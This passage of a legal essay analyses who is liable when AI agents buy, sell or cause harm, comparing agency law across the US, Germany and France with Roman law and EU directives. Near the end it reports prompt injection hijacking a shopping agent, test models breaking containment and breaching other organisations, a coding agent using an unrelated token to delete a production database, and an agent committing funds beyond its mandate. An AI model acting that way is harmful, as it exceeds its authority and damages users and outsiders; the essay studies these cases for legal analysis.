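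National rules on form can also be an obstacle. Under the UN sales convention, some countries, including Argentina and Chile, have reserved the right to require writing for international sales. Kern argues that AI cannot make a binding declaration where such a requirement applies. Article 5 of the Model Law would not necessarily solve this problem, because it removes only the objection that no human reviewed the contract.

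Attribution may be harder when one system serves both sides. A platform could supply a single agent that places Anna's order and accepts it for Bruno. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner would attribute to each party the kind of action that party would otherwise have taken, so the offer would be Anna's and the acceptance would be Bruno's. This works for a simple sale, but it is less clear what to do if the system negotiates with itself and produces a price that does not follow from either user's instructions.

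The Model Law also has no rule for determining what a user knows. Its drafters considered allowing a person's state of mind to be inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which she used it, but dropped the idea because national requirements vary too much. A judge would still have to decide whether to treat Anna as knowing about water damage that only her agent had read about.

The drafters also considered a duty to disclose information about automated systems and left it to other legislation. This omission matters more to Anna than the missing rule on knowledge, because article 8 depends on what Bruno knew or should have known. If agents had to state their spending limits, she would have had a defence in the café case. Without that duty, the result depends on whether the provider built the agent to disclose its limits.

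## Apparent authority and acts beyond authority

A rule of attribution makes the order Anna's act, but any court that borrows from agency law will also ask whether her software had authority to place it. If her €2,000 limit restricted that authority, Bruno would usually argue *apparent authority*, which can bind a principal to an act she never authorised. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals trying to escape liability typically argue that nobody was acting as their agent, or that the agent went beyond its limits. Apparent authority can defeat both arguments.

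### An appearance that the principal caused

Apparent authority requires that somebody appear to have authority, that the principal have caused that appearance, and that the counterparty reasonably rely on it. The standard American wording is in section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which requires a reasonable belief "traceable to the principal's manifestations". Anna makes such a manifestation if she introduces Carlo, her human buyer, to Bruno. She probably also makes one if she lets Carlo order in the café's name for months and pays the bills.

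The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. This matters for software because language models sometimes make false statements about themselves. If Anna's agent falsely told Bruno that she had allowed it to spend up to €10,000, he could not rely on that message alone. He would have to point to something Anna did, such as connecting the agent to the café's e-mail account.

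The instruction also requires the counterparty to have relied on the appearance to his detriment, whereas section 2.03 mentions only a reasonable belief. Suppose Anna notices the order after five minutes and cancels it before Bruno has packed any sacks. Under section 2.03 she may already be bound by a contract, but under the instruction Bruno has no case because he has lost nothing.

Two neighbouring sections of the Restatement cover cases in which the principal made no manifestation. Under section 2.05, a person who carelessly caused a false belief in someone's authority can be liable to a counterparty who changed his position because of it. Under section 2.06, a principal unknown to the counterparty cannot rely on private instructions that give her agent less authority than an outsider would have expected if he had known of her. This rule would help Bruno if Carlo had ordered the beans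 without mentioning Anna.

### Tolerated and apparent authority in Germany

The German code itself covers only appearances that the principal creates on purpose. In the Federal Ministry of Justice translation, section 171 lets a counterparty rely on an announcement that someone has authority until the principal revokes it in the same way she made it. Section 173 removes this protection from anyone who knew or ought to have known that the authority had ended. The rule fits software quite well. If Anna's website named her agent as the café's purchasing contact, and she later changed the agent's settings so that it could only compare prices, she would have to correct the website too.

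German courts added two doctrines for cases where authority appears to exist although nobody announced it. *Tolerated authority* exists when the principal knowingly lets someone act as her representative and the counterparty is entitled to conclude that she authorised it. *Apparent authority*, in the narrower German sense, covers a principal who did not know of the conduct but could have discovered and prevented it with proper care. The counterparty must also have been entitled to assume that she knew and approved.

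The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied both definitions to an online account in *Vertragliche Haftung für unbefugte Nutzung eines eBay-Mitgliedskontos* (2011). In March 2008 someone used a woman's password-protected eBay account to auction the complete fittings of a bar, starting at €1. A bidder offered up to €1,000. The seller withdrew the auction a day later, and the bidder, who valued the fittings at €33,820, sued the account holder for the €32,820 difference. The courts accepted that her fiancé had placed the listing. He had come across her login details by chance and used them while she was staying with her mother.

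The bidder lost. The woman had not tolerated the listing, because she knew nothing about it. Her fiancé also lacked apparent authority, which normally requires conduct of some duration and frequency. He had never used the account before, and she had no reason to expect him to. The bidder argued that she had failed to protect her password, but the court held that carelessness of this kind does not create a contract. By default, German law places the risk that a representative lacks authority on the person who deals with him.

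Bruno would find this hard to overcome on a first order. If Anna's agent had bought from him every fortnight for a year and she had paid every invoice, he could rely on that history, though more for orders of the usual size than for 375 kg. Universität Heidelberg's *Ergänzungen zur Sitzung am 13.11.2019*, a set of teaching notes, reports that courts mostly look for duration and frequency in cases of tolerated authority as well. Where courts do not look for them, the principal has probably granted real authority by her conduct.

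Scholars disagree mainly about whether to bind a principal who did not know what the agent was doing. Ahlering (2018), in *Bedeutung und Wandel des Arguments der Duldungsvollmacht seit der Entstehung des BGB*, traces how lawyers first explained tolerated authority as a tacit grant and later as liability for an appearance. The tacit grant was something of a fiction, but the principal at least knew of the agent's conduct. Because a merely negligent principal has agreed to nothing, Werner Flume, a leading scholar of German private law, rejected apparent authority as a general doctrine. In his view, negligence should lead to a claim for compensation, not a contract.

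A second dispute is whether the principal can later avoid the contract for mistake. According to a model answer from Universität Trier, the prevailing view is that she cannot, because nobody can undo an appearance retroactively. Others reply that she should not be worse off than someone who really granted authority by mistake. Flume's objection matters more to users of AI agents than this dispute. Anna's mistake, if she made one, was poor supervision, and on his view she would owe Bruno his wasted costs rather than €9,000.

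### The French rule without fault

French law is more generous to the counterparty. In May 1953 the chairman of the Banque Canadienne signed a guarantee of 700,000 francs to the state property administration for a company that salvaged wrecks. When the administration demanded payment, the bank replied that its articles required two signatures for such a guarantee and the chairman had signed alone. It also argued that an apparent mandate requires some fault by the principal.

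The full court of the Cour de cassation (1962) disagreed, holding that a principal can owe performance without being at fault if the counterparty's belief about the extent of the agent's powers was legitimate. The belief is legitimate if the circumstances allowed the counterparty not to check the exact limits of those powers. The bank had also argued that the administration was careless not to ask for a special power of attorney, but the court treated this as a question of fact that it could not reopen.

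Thioye (2004), in *De la notion de mandat apparent et de ses conséquences*, calls apparent mandate the most frequent application of a broader theory of appearance, which lawyers sum up in the Latin maxim that a common error makes law. Article 1156 has codified the rule since 2016. In the translation by French Business Law, an act without authority or beyond it has no effect against the principal unless the counterparty legitimately believed in the authority, "in particular because of the principal's conduct or statements". The words "in particular" leave room for beliefs that rest on something other than the principal's behaviour, whereas an American court must trace the belief back to the principal.

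An American court would ask what Anna had conveyed to others, and a German court would also ask whether she had known or been careless. A French court could hold her to the order even if she had configured her agent perfectly, so long as a coffee merchant in Bruno's position had no reason to check its authority. The French result is hard on a careful user, but its best justification is that Anna chose to let software trade for her and Bruno had no part in that choice.

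### When no appearance binds the principal

If Bruno cannot rely on an appearance of authority, the contract is provisionally ineffective until the principal ratifies or refuses it (Universität des Saarlandes, *Vertretung*). Ratification applies retroactively under section 184 of the German Civil Code, so the parties have a contract from the date of the order at the price in the order.

Anna can therefore wait and ratify only if the price of coffee rises. Section 178 reduces the unfairness by letting Bruno withdraw before she ratifies, provided he did not know that authority was lacking. Article 1156 similarly lets a French seller who was unaware of the problem have the contract annulled before the principal ratifies.

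If Anna refuses to ratify, section 179 gives Bruno a claim against Carlo. If Carlo knew he had no authority, Bruno can choose between making Carlo take the beans for €9,000 and claiming damages, which would be €1,500 if another café buys the beans for €7,500. If Carlo didn't know, he owes only what Bruno lost by relying on him, such as €150 for freight, and never more than the contract was worth to Bruno. If Bruno had spent €2,000 preparing the delivery, he could recover at most €1,500.

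Carlo owes nothing if Bruno knew or should have known that Carlo lacked authority. He also owes nothing if apparent authority already makes the contract effective, according to Universität Siegen's *Prüfungsstruktur bei der Haftung des Vertreters ohne Vertretungsmacht nach § 179 BGB*. Bruno's claim against Carlo, the unauthorised agent, is therefore a fallback for an innocent counterparty who has no claim against the principal. The disappointed bidder in the eBay case could have brought this claim against the fiancé, according to teaching notes from Universität Trier.

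### The missing defendant

Nobody can bring this claim against software, which cannot pay damages or appear in court. Bruno is worse off only if he did not know of the limits Anna set and she is still not bound. If the appearance of authority binds her, he has a contract with her and does not need another defendant. If he knew of the limits, he would have had no claim against Carlo either. German law already leaves the third party without this claim when the unauthorised representative is a minor acting without a parent's approval, but it does so to protect the minor, and software needs no such protection.

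Several people could take Carlo's place. The simplest candidate is the user, and a rule such as article 7 of the Model Law, which attributes the system's acts to her, supports this choice. But if she then owes the full €9,000, Bruno is better off than if he had dealt with a human agent who honestly misjudged his own authority.

The provider is the next candidate for liability. If it counted as Anna's legal agent, as some American lawyers suggest, the third party could sue a solvent defendant under section 179 or a similar rule. But the provider may never have seen the order, so it would be an odd representative.

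Müller would go further and recognise the digital agent as a legal person that can represent its user. The agent would then need a fund like the digital peculium to pay Bruno. Compulsory insurance, which McCullagh considers for hacked systems, would provide the money without making the agent a legal person.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, suggests asking which human or company was in the best position to prevent the harm, and calls the American position unsettled. In the café case, the provider could have blocked orders above Anna's €2,000 limit, Anna could have asked for confirmation of every large order, and Bruno could have phoned the café. A sensible compromise would be for Anna to compensate Bruno for his wasted costs and then claim them from the provider. Section 179 reserves the harsher liability for agents who knew they had no authority, and it is doubtful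 that software can know this in the sense the section requires.

### Whether a tool needs apparent authority

DeMott regards AI agents as instruments, not legal agents, but according to Mik, she still thinks apparent agency and apparent authority could serve as "anchor points for liability" when a person holds out a "non-person tool" in dealings with others. This approach is attractive because a firm could not escape liability by saying it had never instructed its software to make an offer. Customers cannot see the instructions or tell whether the software is working properly.

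Mik objects that apparent authority is redundant if an AI agent is a tool, because its user is liable anyway. Mik also objects that the doctrine presupposes that the counterparty perceives two parties, an agent and a principal, and doubts that a customer who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's website distinguishes the bot from Amazon. The difficulty grows if the software works invisibly in the background, or if two AI agents deal with each other.

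The first objection is mostly right about Anna. On a pure tool theory, she placed the order herself, and Bruno doesn't need to prove an appearance of authority. But a court still has to decide what happens when the counterparty knew that the software was exceeding its limits. Under apparent authority, the principal isn't bound, because the counterparty had no reasonable belief to protect. A court that rejects the doctrine has to reach the same result by interpreting the order or applying the law of mistake.

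The second objection depends on the kind of software. Bruno sees two parties when a buyer's agent introduces itself as the purchasing assistant of Anna's café, while a customer using a shop's chatbot usually sees only one. German law would not treat this difference as decisive. In the eBay case, the bidder thought he was dealing with the account holder herself, yet the BGH applied the rules on representation by analogy because someone else had acted under her name. The same analogy could cover the messages Muse sent from Matt Robb's account, which gave the keyboard's buyer no hint that anyone but Robb was writing.

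Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, takes DeMott's idea further and argues that apparent authority should bind firms to what their customer-service chatbots promise. The firm chooses, sets up and monitors the chatbot, while a customer cannot check whether a promise is authorised. Hinojosa thinks existing doctrine covers this without any expansion of agency law, but that is doubtful. Although section 2.03 of the Restatement refers to "an agent or other actor", section 3.05, on who can act for others, refers only to persons. A court could, and perhaps should, apply the doctrine to software, but doing so would expand agency law.

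### Air Canada's chatbot

Both sides cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt booked flights both ways and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

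Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

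The tribunal applied the tort of *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, made a false or misleading statement, did so negligently, and caused a loss through Moffatt's reasonable reliance. The tribunal found all of this and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. With interest of $36.14 and fees of $125, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The tribunal seems to have made two small arithmetic errors. The fares it lists add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced fares to $969.48, not $979.48, so on its own figures Moffatt should have received $20 more.

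The tribunal therefore did not hold that a chatbot has apparent authority, or even that it can make a contract. The distinction affects the remedy, because damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, while a contract entitles them to what the other side promised. In Moffatt's case the two amounts were much the same, because the tribunal measured the loss against the bereavement fare.

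Claims in contract and misrepresentation would lead to different remedies in an incident that Hinojosa describes. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount, until it reached 80% and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The business cancelled the order and returned the deposit. If the goods normally cost £10,000, a contract would entitle the customer to buy them for £2,000. A misrepresentation claim would recover the deposit and perhaps some wasted expenses. The customer would also have trouble establishing apparent authority, since someone who needs an hour to persuade a chatbot has reason to doubt that the owner agrees to the discount.

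*Moffatt* carries limited weight because it is a small-claims decision made on written submissions, and Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it relied on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private lawyers, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem superficial, though he expected many similar cases to follow.

### A price too good to be true

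In a judgment reproduced by the law firm Caspers Mock, a German appeal court considered the case of a car owner who ended an eBay auction after eight minutes. Under eBay's terms, ending an auction early generally produced a contract with the highest bidder. One bidder had been prepared to pay up to €1,100, but the bidding had reached only about €5, and he demanded the car for that sum. The owner could not avoid the contract for mistake, but the court refused the bidder's claim for damages because insisting on such a bargain was an abuse of rights under section 242 of the code, the general rule on good faith.

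Good faith can thus lead to the same result as apparent authority. Suppose Anna's agent listed her €3,000 espresso machine for €5. A buyer could hardly believe that she had authorised this, so there would be no apparent authority. If the court treated the listing as her own declaration, it could still rely on section 242 to refuse to enforce the sale. A low price alone should not be enough, though, since people go to auctions to find bargains. The fittings in the 2011 case were worth more than thirty times the bid, and the court decided on the basis of authority without relying on the price.

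None of this helps Anna with the beans, since €24 a kilo would not have made an honest merchant suspicious.

### Anna's limits, hidden and published

If the limits are hidden from Bruno, the outcome depends on which legal system applies and what he could see. American law would probably bind Anna if she had let the agent order in the café's name, unless 375 kg looked absurd for a café that size. A French court would ask whether Bruno could legitimately skip checking the agent's authority, and he probably could for an ordinary coffee purchase. In Germany, if the limit restricted the agent's authority and this was the first order, Bruno might have no claim against anyone.

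If the agent's order states that the agent may spend at most €2,000 at a time, Bruno can no longer reasonably believe that it may spend €9,000. The order then does not bind Anna in any of the three systems unless she ratifies it. A Roman shopkeeper got the same protection by posting a legible notice outside the shop. Bruno cannot hold Anna to a contract for €2,000 either, because the order was for 375 kg and nobody agreed to a smaller sale.

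The outcome is less clear if Anna publishes the limit somewhere Bruno doesn't look, such as a register of AI agents. French law suggests that publication is not conclusive. By statute, only the president of a certain type of French company can represent it, unless he has delegated the power. One such company argued that its customer should have checked for a delegation. The Cour de cassation held that the statutory rule did not by itself prevent the customer from relying on an apparent mandate. But if a seller's software can look up an agent's limit in a fraction of a second, a court will find it harder to say that the circumstances excused the seller from checking.

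Anna has a commercial reason to keep some of her agent's limits private. If Bruno learns that the agent may pay €20 a kilo, he is unlikely to offer the beans for €18. She would do better to publish the order limit and keep the price limit to herself, but then the price limit does not protect her against outsiders. If the agent orders 83 kg at €24 a kilo, for €1,992, the order is within the limit Bruno can see, and she should have to pay.

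The agent might also split the purchase into five orders of 75 kg, each costing €1,800. Anna said nothing about placing several orders in one day. Riedl and Desai (2025) observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that lawyers and computer scientists both recognise this problem of under-specification. No single order exceeds the published limit, so Bruno may rely on each one at first. When the fifth arrives within an hour, it should be obvious to him that the agent is evading the limit. German law would then let Anna raise the defence of abuse of authority.

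### Two agents with nobody watching

If Bruno also sells through an AI agent, nobody on his side reads the order before the contract is made, so nobody forms the belief that apparent authority protects. Taken literally, the doctrine would never apply between two AI agents. A court could avoid this by asking what Bruno would reasonably have believed if he had read the exchange himself. The German court took a similar approach when an airline's system accepted a passenger called "not yet known".

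The same test should apply to notice, so a limit that Anna's agent sent in a data field should count even if Bruno's system ignored the field. Otherwise sellers would have an incentive to build software that discards such information. The limit should not count if it appeared in a format that no seller's system could be expected to process, just as a human merchant does not have notice of a letter in a language he can't read.

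### An agent hijacked by hostile text

An attacker can hide instructions in the web pages and messages an AI agent reads, and the model may follow them as though they came from its user. The Regulatory Review lists this vulnerability to manipulation among the features that strain existing law. Suppose hidden text on a coffee review site makes Anna's agent order the 375 kg from Bruno. If Bruno planted the text, he has no claim, because he could not reasonably believe the agent had authority to place the order. The case is difficult if Bruno is as innocent as Anna.

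The eBay judgment is the nearest precedent, and it favours Anna. This was the first time an outsider had misused her access, and the BGH held that carelessness about security was not enough to bind the account holder. The court also refused to presume that whoever uses a registered account is its owner, because criminals could easily steal login details. Sellers who know that attackers can hijack shopping agents are in a similar position.

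However, the fiancé used an account he had no permission to touch, whereas Anna had switched her agent on to buy coffee, and the attacker exploited the discretion she had given it. If a swindler had used a forged market report to talk Carlo into the purchase, Carlo would still have had his authority. The outcome should therefore depend on what the attacker made the agent do. Anna set the agent up to make transactions like an order for beans, so she should bear the risk of deception there to the same extent as with Carlo. If the attacker used the agent to sell her espresso machine, or stole her login and placed the order himself, the eBay judgment fits much better.

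Other legal systems may set different limits on a user's liability. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a user who carelessly left a known security hole open could be liable to a seller who had already shipped the goods. French law does not require fault, so a court there could bind even a careful user if the seller's belief in the agent's authority was legitimate.

If a provider's standard terms made Anna responsible for all activities on her account, that clause would probably not help Bruno in Germany. eBay's conditions made members responsible for "all activities" on their accounts, but the BGH held that this clause gave other users no claim. If the clause had been meant to give them one, it would have been invalid, because it would also have made members liable for misuse they could not have prevented.

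If the order does not bind Anna, the fiancé's counterpart is the attacker, whom Bruno will rarely be able to find. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, McCullagh concludes that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable for a hijacked system only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. He finds that this leaves a gap in victims' remedies, which he thinks supports considering strict liability by statute, compulsory insurance or a comparable reform.

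## Harm to outsiders and recourse against the provider

Suppose Anna's agent, while comparing coffee prices, sends so many requests to the website of another merchant, Clara, that the site crashes for a day and she loses €3,000 in sales. Clara has no order to enforce, and she never formed a belief about what the agent was allowed to do. Even if a rule of attribution makes the requests Anna's act, it doesn't make them wrongful. A cap on Anna's liability should not bind Clara, because she could not have refused to deal with the agent.

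Clara must therefore rely on the law of wrongs. The Roman jurists made much the same distinction between contracts and wrongs. A son under his father's power could have a peculium, as a slave could. But when something fell on a passer-by from a room the son had rented, Ulpian refused the victim an action on the peculium against the father, because the claim did not arise from a contract (Digest 9.3.1.7).

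### Pay or hand over the slave

Noxal liability was the master's duty to pay for a slave's wrong or surrender the slave. It covered theft and property damage, among other wrongs. Gaius's textbook explains that it would be unjust for a slave's misconduct to cost the master more than the slave himself (*Fourth Commentary*, 4.75). The rule is older than this justification. *The Slave as Man (cont.)* (2010), a chapter in the online edition of Buckland's 1908 book on Roman slavery, traces the rule to private vengeance. Victims at first agreed to take money instead of revenge, and later they had a right to the money unless the master surrendered the slave.

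The slave's value was thus the most an innocent master could lose. If the damages were 5,000 sesterces, the master would hand over a slave worth 2,000 but pay the damages to keep one worth 8,000.

Liability followed the slave. If the master sold him before the victim sued, the buyer became the defendant, and if the master freed him, the victim could sue the former slave directly. But a master who knew what his slave was about to do, and could have stopped him, remained liable even after selling or freeing him. Under Digest 9.4.2 and 9.4.3, he owed the full damages and could not surrender the slave instead. Paul gives the example of a master who sees his slave do harm on the far bank of a river. That master knows of the harm but can't prevent it, so he may still surrender the slave.

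Scholars disagree about which wrongs this exception covered. Giménez-Candela argued that it originally applied only to wrongful damage under a statute, the *lex Aquilia*, and that Justinian's compilers extended it to theft and other wrongs. Tellegen-Couperus (2008), in *The limits of culpa levissima*, replies that the texts contain no trace of this distinction. On both views, a master who knew of the wrong was fully liable for damage to property, the Roman category closest to much of the harm that software does.

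The defendant was normally the slave's owner, even if somebody else was using the slave. Paul allows the action against the owner of a slave who is on loan. Pomponius goes further in Digest 9.4.18, holding that someone who has the right to use another person's slave is not liable for the slave's thefts, and can sue the owner if the slave steals from him. Anna subscribes to her agent, so on this model Clara would sue the provider. The rules on appointment, by contrast, made Anna the defendant.

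In Roman law, the choice between payment and surrender did not depend on a culprit with a mind. A slave's wrong usually required some fault on his part, which seems to rule out software, but the owner of an animal had the same choice. In *The Digest or Pandects. Book IX*, Ulpian says that an animal cannot commit a wrong in law because it lacks reason, yet its owner must still pay for the damage or give the animal up.

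### What surrender could mean for software

A slave could not be copied, so a master who surrendered him lost something of value and the victim gained it. If the provider gave Clara a copy of the agent, it would lose almost nothing and she would gain something worth about as much as a subscription. If it had to give her the underlying model and delete every other copy, she might receive an asset worth billions for a loss of €3,000, so the provider would pay the €3,000 instead. Surrender would therefore either reduce the provider's liability to almost nothing or not limit it at all.

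The problem is clearer when there are several victims. Ulpian awarded the slave to whichever victim obtained judgment first, since the master couldn't give him to everybody. A provider could give every victim a copy of an AI agent, but none would be much better off. A provider might also try to end a claim by deleting the version that caused the harm, since a master owed nothing under this action if the slave had died before the case was properly under way.

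Withdrawing a faulty version resembles surrender in one respect, since it stops whatever caused the harm from doing more in the same place. That helps the public but doesn't pay Clara, so it is a better remedy for a regulator than for her.

The exception for knowing masters is much easier to apply to AI providers. If the provider's staff see that agents are overloading websites and could slow the agents down, but do nothing, they are in the position of a master who watches his slave do harm and doesn't stop him. The exception is harder to apply to a provider that receives the data but has nobody looking at it. Ulpian required both knowledge of the harm and the power to prevent it, and this provider has only the power.

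Another rule in the same book of the Digest avoids this difficulty. The praetor gave an action for double damages against whoever lived in a building from which something fell or was poured onto people below, and the victim did not have to prove negligence. If several people shared a room and nobody could tell who had thrown the object, the victim could sue any of them for the full amount, and the others had to contribute. A host was liable for his guest. If a slave had acted without his master's knowledge, the master could still surrender him instead of paying damages. Otherwise, liability depended on who controlled the place the harm came from. For a data centre, control is easier to establish than what the operator knew.

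### Helpers in the German code

Modern German law has two main rules on liability for helpers. Section 278 of the Civil Code applies when somebody uses a helper to perform an existing obligation. Suppose Anna has promised to deliver coffee to an office on Monday, and her helper Carlo carelessly books the courier for Tuesday. His fault counts as hers, and she cannot defend herself by proving that she chose him well.

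Clara had no contract with Anna, so she would have to rely on section 831. In the translation LawEuro reproduces, the section covers anyone who "uses another person to perform a task". Anna is liable for damage that Carlo unlawfully causes in carrying out his task, unless she proves that she selected and supervised him with reasonable care, or that the damage would have happened anyway.

Both sections are about persons, so a court could extend them to software only by analogy. The analogy is harder under section 278, because that section makes a person liable for a helper's fault, and software cannot be at fault in the code's sense. If the agent books the courier for Tuesday, the office has to rely on Anna's own fault, which the code presumes unless she disproves it. Teubner's proposal to treat the agent's misconduct as a breach would remove that defence.

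Section 831 requires only that the helper cause damage unlawfully, not that the helper be at fault, so the analogy is easier to draw. But it helps the victim less, because Anna could avoid liability by showing that she had picked a reputable agent and set sensible limits. The main effect would be to shift the burden of proof to Anna from Clara, who knows nothing about how Anna runs her café.

Even then, Clara could lose her case for a reason unrelated to AI. Germany's general tort law protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not wealth as such. Courts also protect an established business, but mainly against interference aimed at it, and an accidental flood of requests probably isn't aimed at anyone.

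American law has no exact equivalent of section 831. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025), a principal can be liable for negligently selecting or supervising an agent. The principal can also be vicariously liable for what an agent does within the scope of its employment, even if the principal was not negligent. Vicarious liability does not normally cover the acts of independent contractors, but Gabison and Xian assume that users control AI agents enough for it to apply. This is a large assumption about someone like Anna, who sets a price limit but has no influence over how often the software contacts a website.

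### Defective software under EU law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

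A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court judging this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

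The directive makes claims easier to prove but limits who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim, and they can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property other than the product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property that the claimant uses only for professional purposes, and data used even partly for such purposes. If an agent ruined a laptop that Clara uses both at home and for her business, she could claim for the laptop but not for a file that served both purposes.

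Her €3,000 loss is purely financial, so the directive does not cover it. The directive also would not help Bruno or anyone else who only lost money because an agent bought the wrong thing. Its drafters extended it to software, but it largely excludes the harms that AI agents most easily cause by buying, booking and sending messages.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help claimants who relied on national fault rules. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The directive would have covered companies as well as individuals, and any loss that national law compensates. It would not have created a new duty towards Clara, so the German restriction on financial loss would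 have remained. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Sorting cases by the way people use software

Beckers and Teubner, in their 2021 book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the liability rule should depend on the software's social role. They would hold a person or firm that delegates a decision to an autonomous system liable for the system's wrongful decision, as an employer is for a worker's, even if the person or firm selected the system carefully. This requires a standard of wrongful conduct for software. The software could be compared with people or with similar software, but neither standard is attractive. Comparison with people is of little use in Clara's case, because no human buyer could send thousands of requests a minute, and comparison with similar software lets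 a careless industry set its own standard.

Where human and machine contributions are too entangled to separate, Beckers and Teubner would treat the combination as an enterprise and make those behind it liable. But a detailed log can often make it possible to separate the contributions, and a party should not be able to spread its liability to others by keeping poor records. For harm from many interconnected systems, where no single system can be identified as the cause, Beckers and Teubner propose an industry-financed fund to compensate victims. Careful firms would then subsidise careless ones unless each firm's payments reflected its track record.

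*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) analyzes liability by what a person and an agent were doing together when the harm occurred, and logs are central to that analysis. If the person controlled each step, the software was a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the person followed the software's advice, Yao looks to the law on professional negligence and misleading statements. If the person set a goal and the agent chose the means, he applies the test that separates employees from independent contractors, which depends on who controls how the work is done. A user who only sets the goal resembles someone who hires a contractor, so liability should usually fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent's powers unconstrained.

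Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. Overnight, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Yao treats this as an unauthorised means to an authorised end. He uses a separate category, *autonomous drift*, for agents that replace the user's goal with another one. This category borrows from the common-law idea of a *frolic*, in which an employee abandons his work for his own purposes and his employer is no longer liable for him. In cases of drift, Yao holds the developer strictly liable for a defective design and frees the user of liability.

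Under this scheme, Clara should sue the provider, because visiting her website was a means of comparing prices, Anna didn't choose the number of visits, and the provider could have limited it. This result is sensible, and very different from the one that would follow from Gabison and Xian's assumption about control.

Yao's scheme may reward users for knowing little. The vaguer Anna's instructions and the less she monitors the agent, the more it looks like an independent contractor. Yao answers that users who knowingly grant blanket authority can be partly at fault. This covers reckless users, but those who never find out what they have authorised still have an advantage. The frolic is also a poor analogy, because an employee on a frolic remains personally liable and pursues some interest of his own, and software does neither.

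Yao also proposes that developers meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Agents would have to obtain confirmation before high-risk acts, disclose uncertainty, check periodically that they were still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody could secretly alter. A court could hold missing logs against whoever controlled them. The standard seems more useful than the three-way classification, because a judge can check whether a confirmation step existed without deciding what kind of relationship Anna had with her software.

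### The models that broke out of testing

Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that, in the weeks before August 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke containment during tests, reached the open internet and breached other organisations. Stan maintains that nobody can yet say who is liable for an intrusion that no human ordered.

The defendant is easier to identify than this suggests when a developer tests its own model. The developer is then both provider and user, so most of the dispute about which of them should pay disappears. The developer can't easily blame the model either. Yao notes that California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a defence in itself.

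Under ordinary German law, the victims must prove that the developer was careless, which would mean investigating a test environment they have never seen. If section 831 were applied by analogy, the developer would instead have to prove that it took care. The Product Liability Directive would not help, because the victims were organisations and because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has not placed on the market.

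Beckers and Teubner's rule for delegated decisions works well here. Breaking into another organisation's systems is wrongful by any standard, so the difficulty of defining wrongful conduct for software hardly arises, and careful selection of the software would be no defence. Yao's framework adds less, because the developer would probably be the defendant whether the court found that the intrusion was a means of completing the test or a new goal.

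Surrender is the least helpful of the Roman rules, because a company whose systems were breached has no use for an unreleased model, and giving it one would create a new danger. The rule about falling objects fits much better, because the developer controlled the place the harm came from, and people outside could not see into it or protect themselves. That rule would justify strict liability for escapes from testing even in a legal system that required fault for ordinary uses of AI.

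### When the user suffers the loss

Agents can also harm the people they work for. If Carlo overpays for beans, he has broken a contract of mandate, under which he owes Anna care, loyalty and an account of what he did. Software owes her none of these. Roman masters were in a similar position. Gaius says that no obligation could arise between a master and his slave, so a master wronged by his slave had no claim, even after selling or freeing the slave (4.78). But Anna does not own her agent, so her position is closer to that of someone using another man's slave, who, according to Pomponius, could sue the owner.

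The data loss at PocketOS shows how complicated such a claim can be. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the events of 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the company's systems when it encountered mismatched credentials. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and the backups stored with it.

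Railway confirmed the main facts. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that Railway had since recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Before the recovery, rental firms spent a Saturday without records of the customers arriving to collect cars, and PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup while it reconstructed bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

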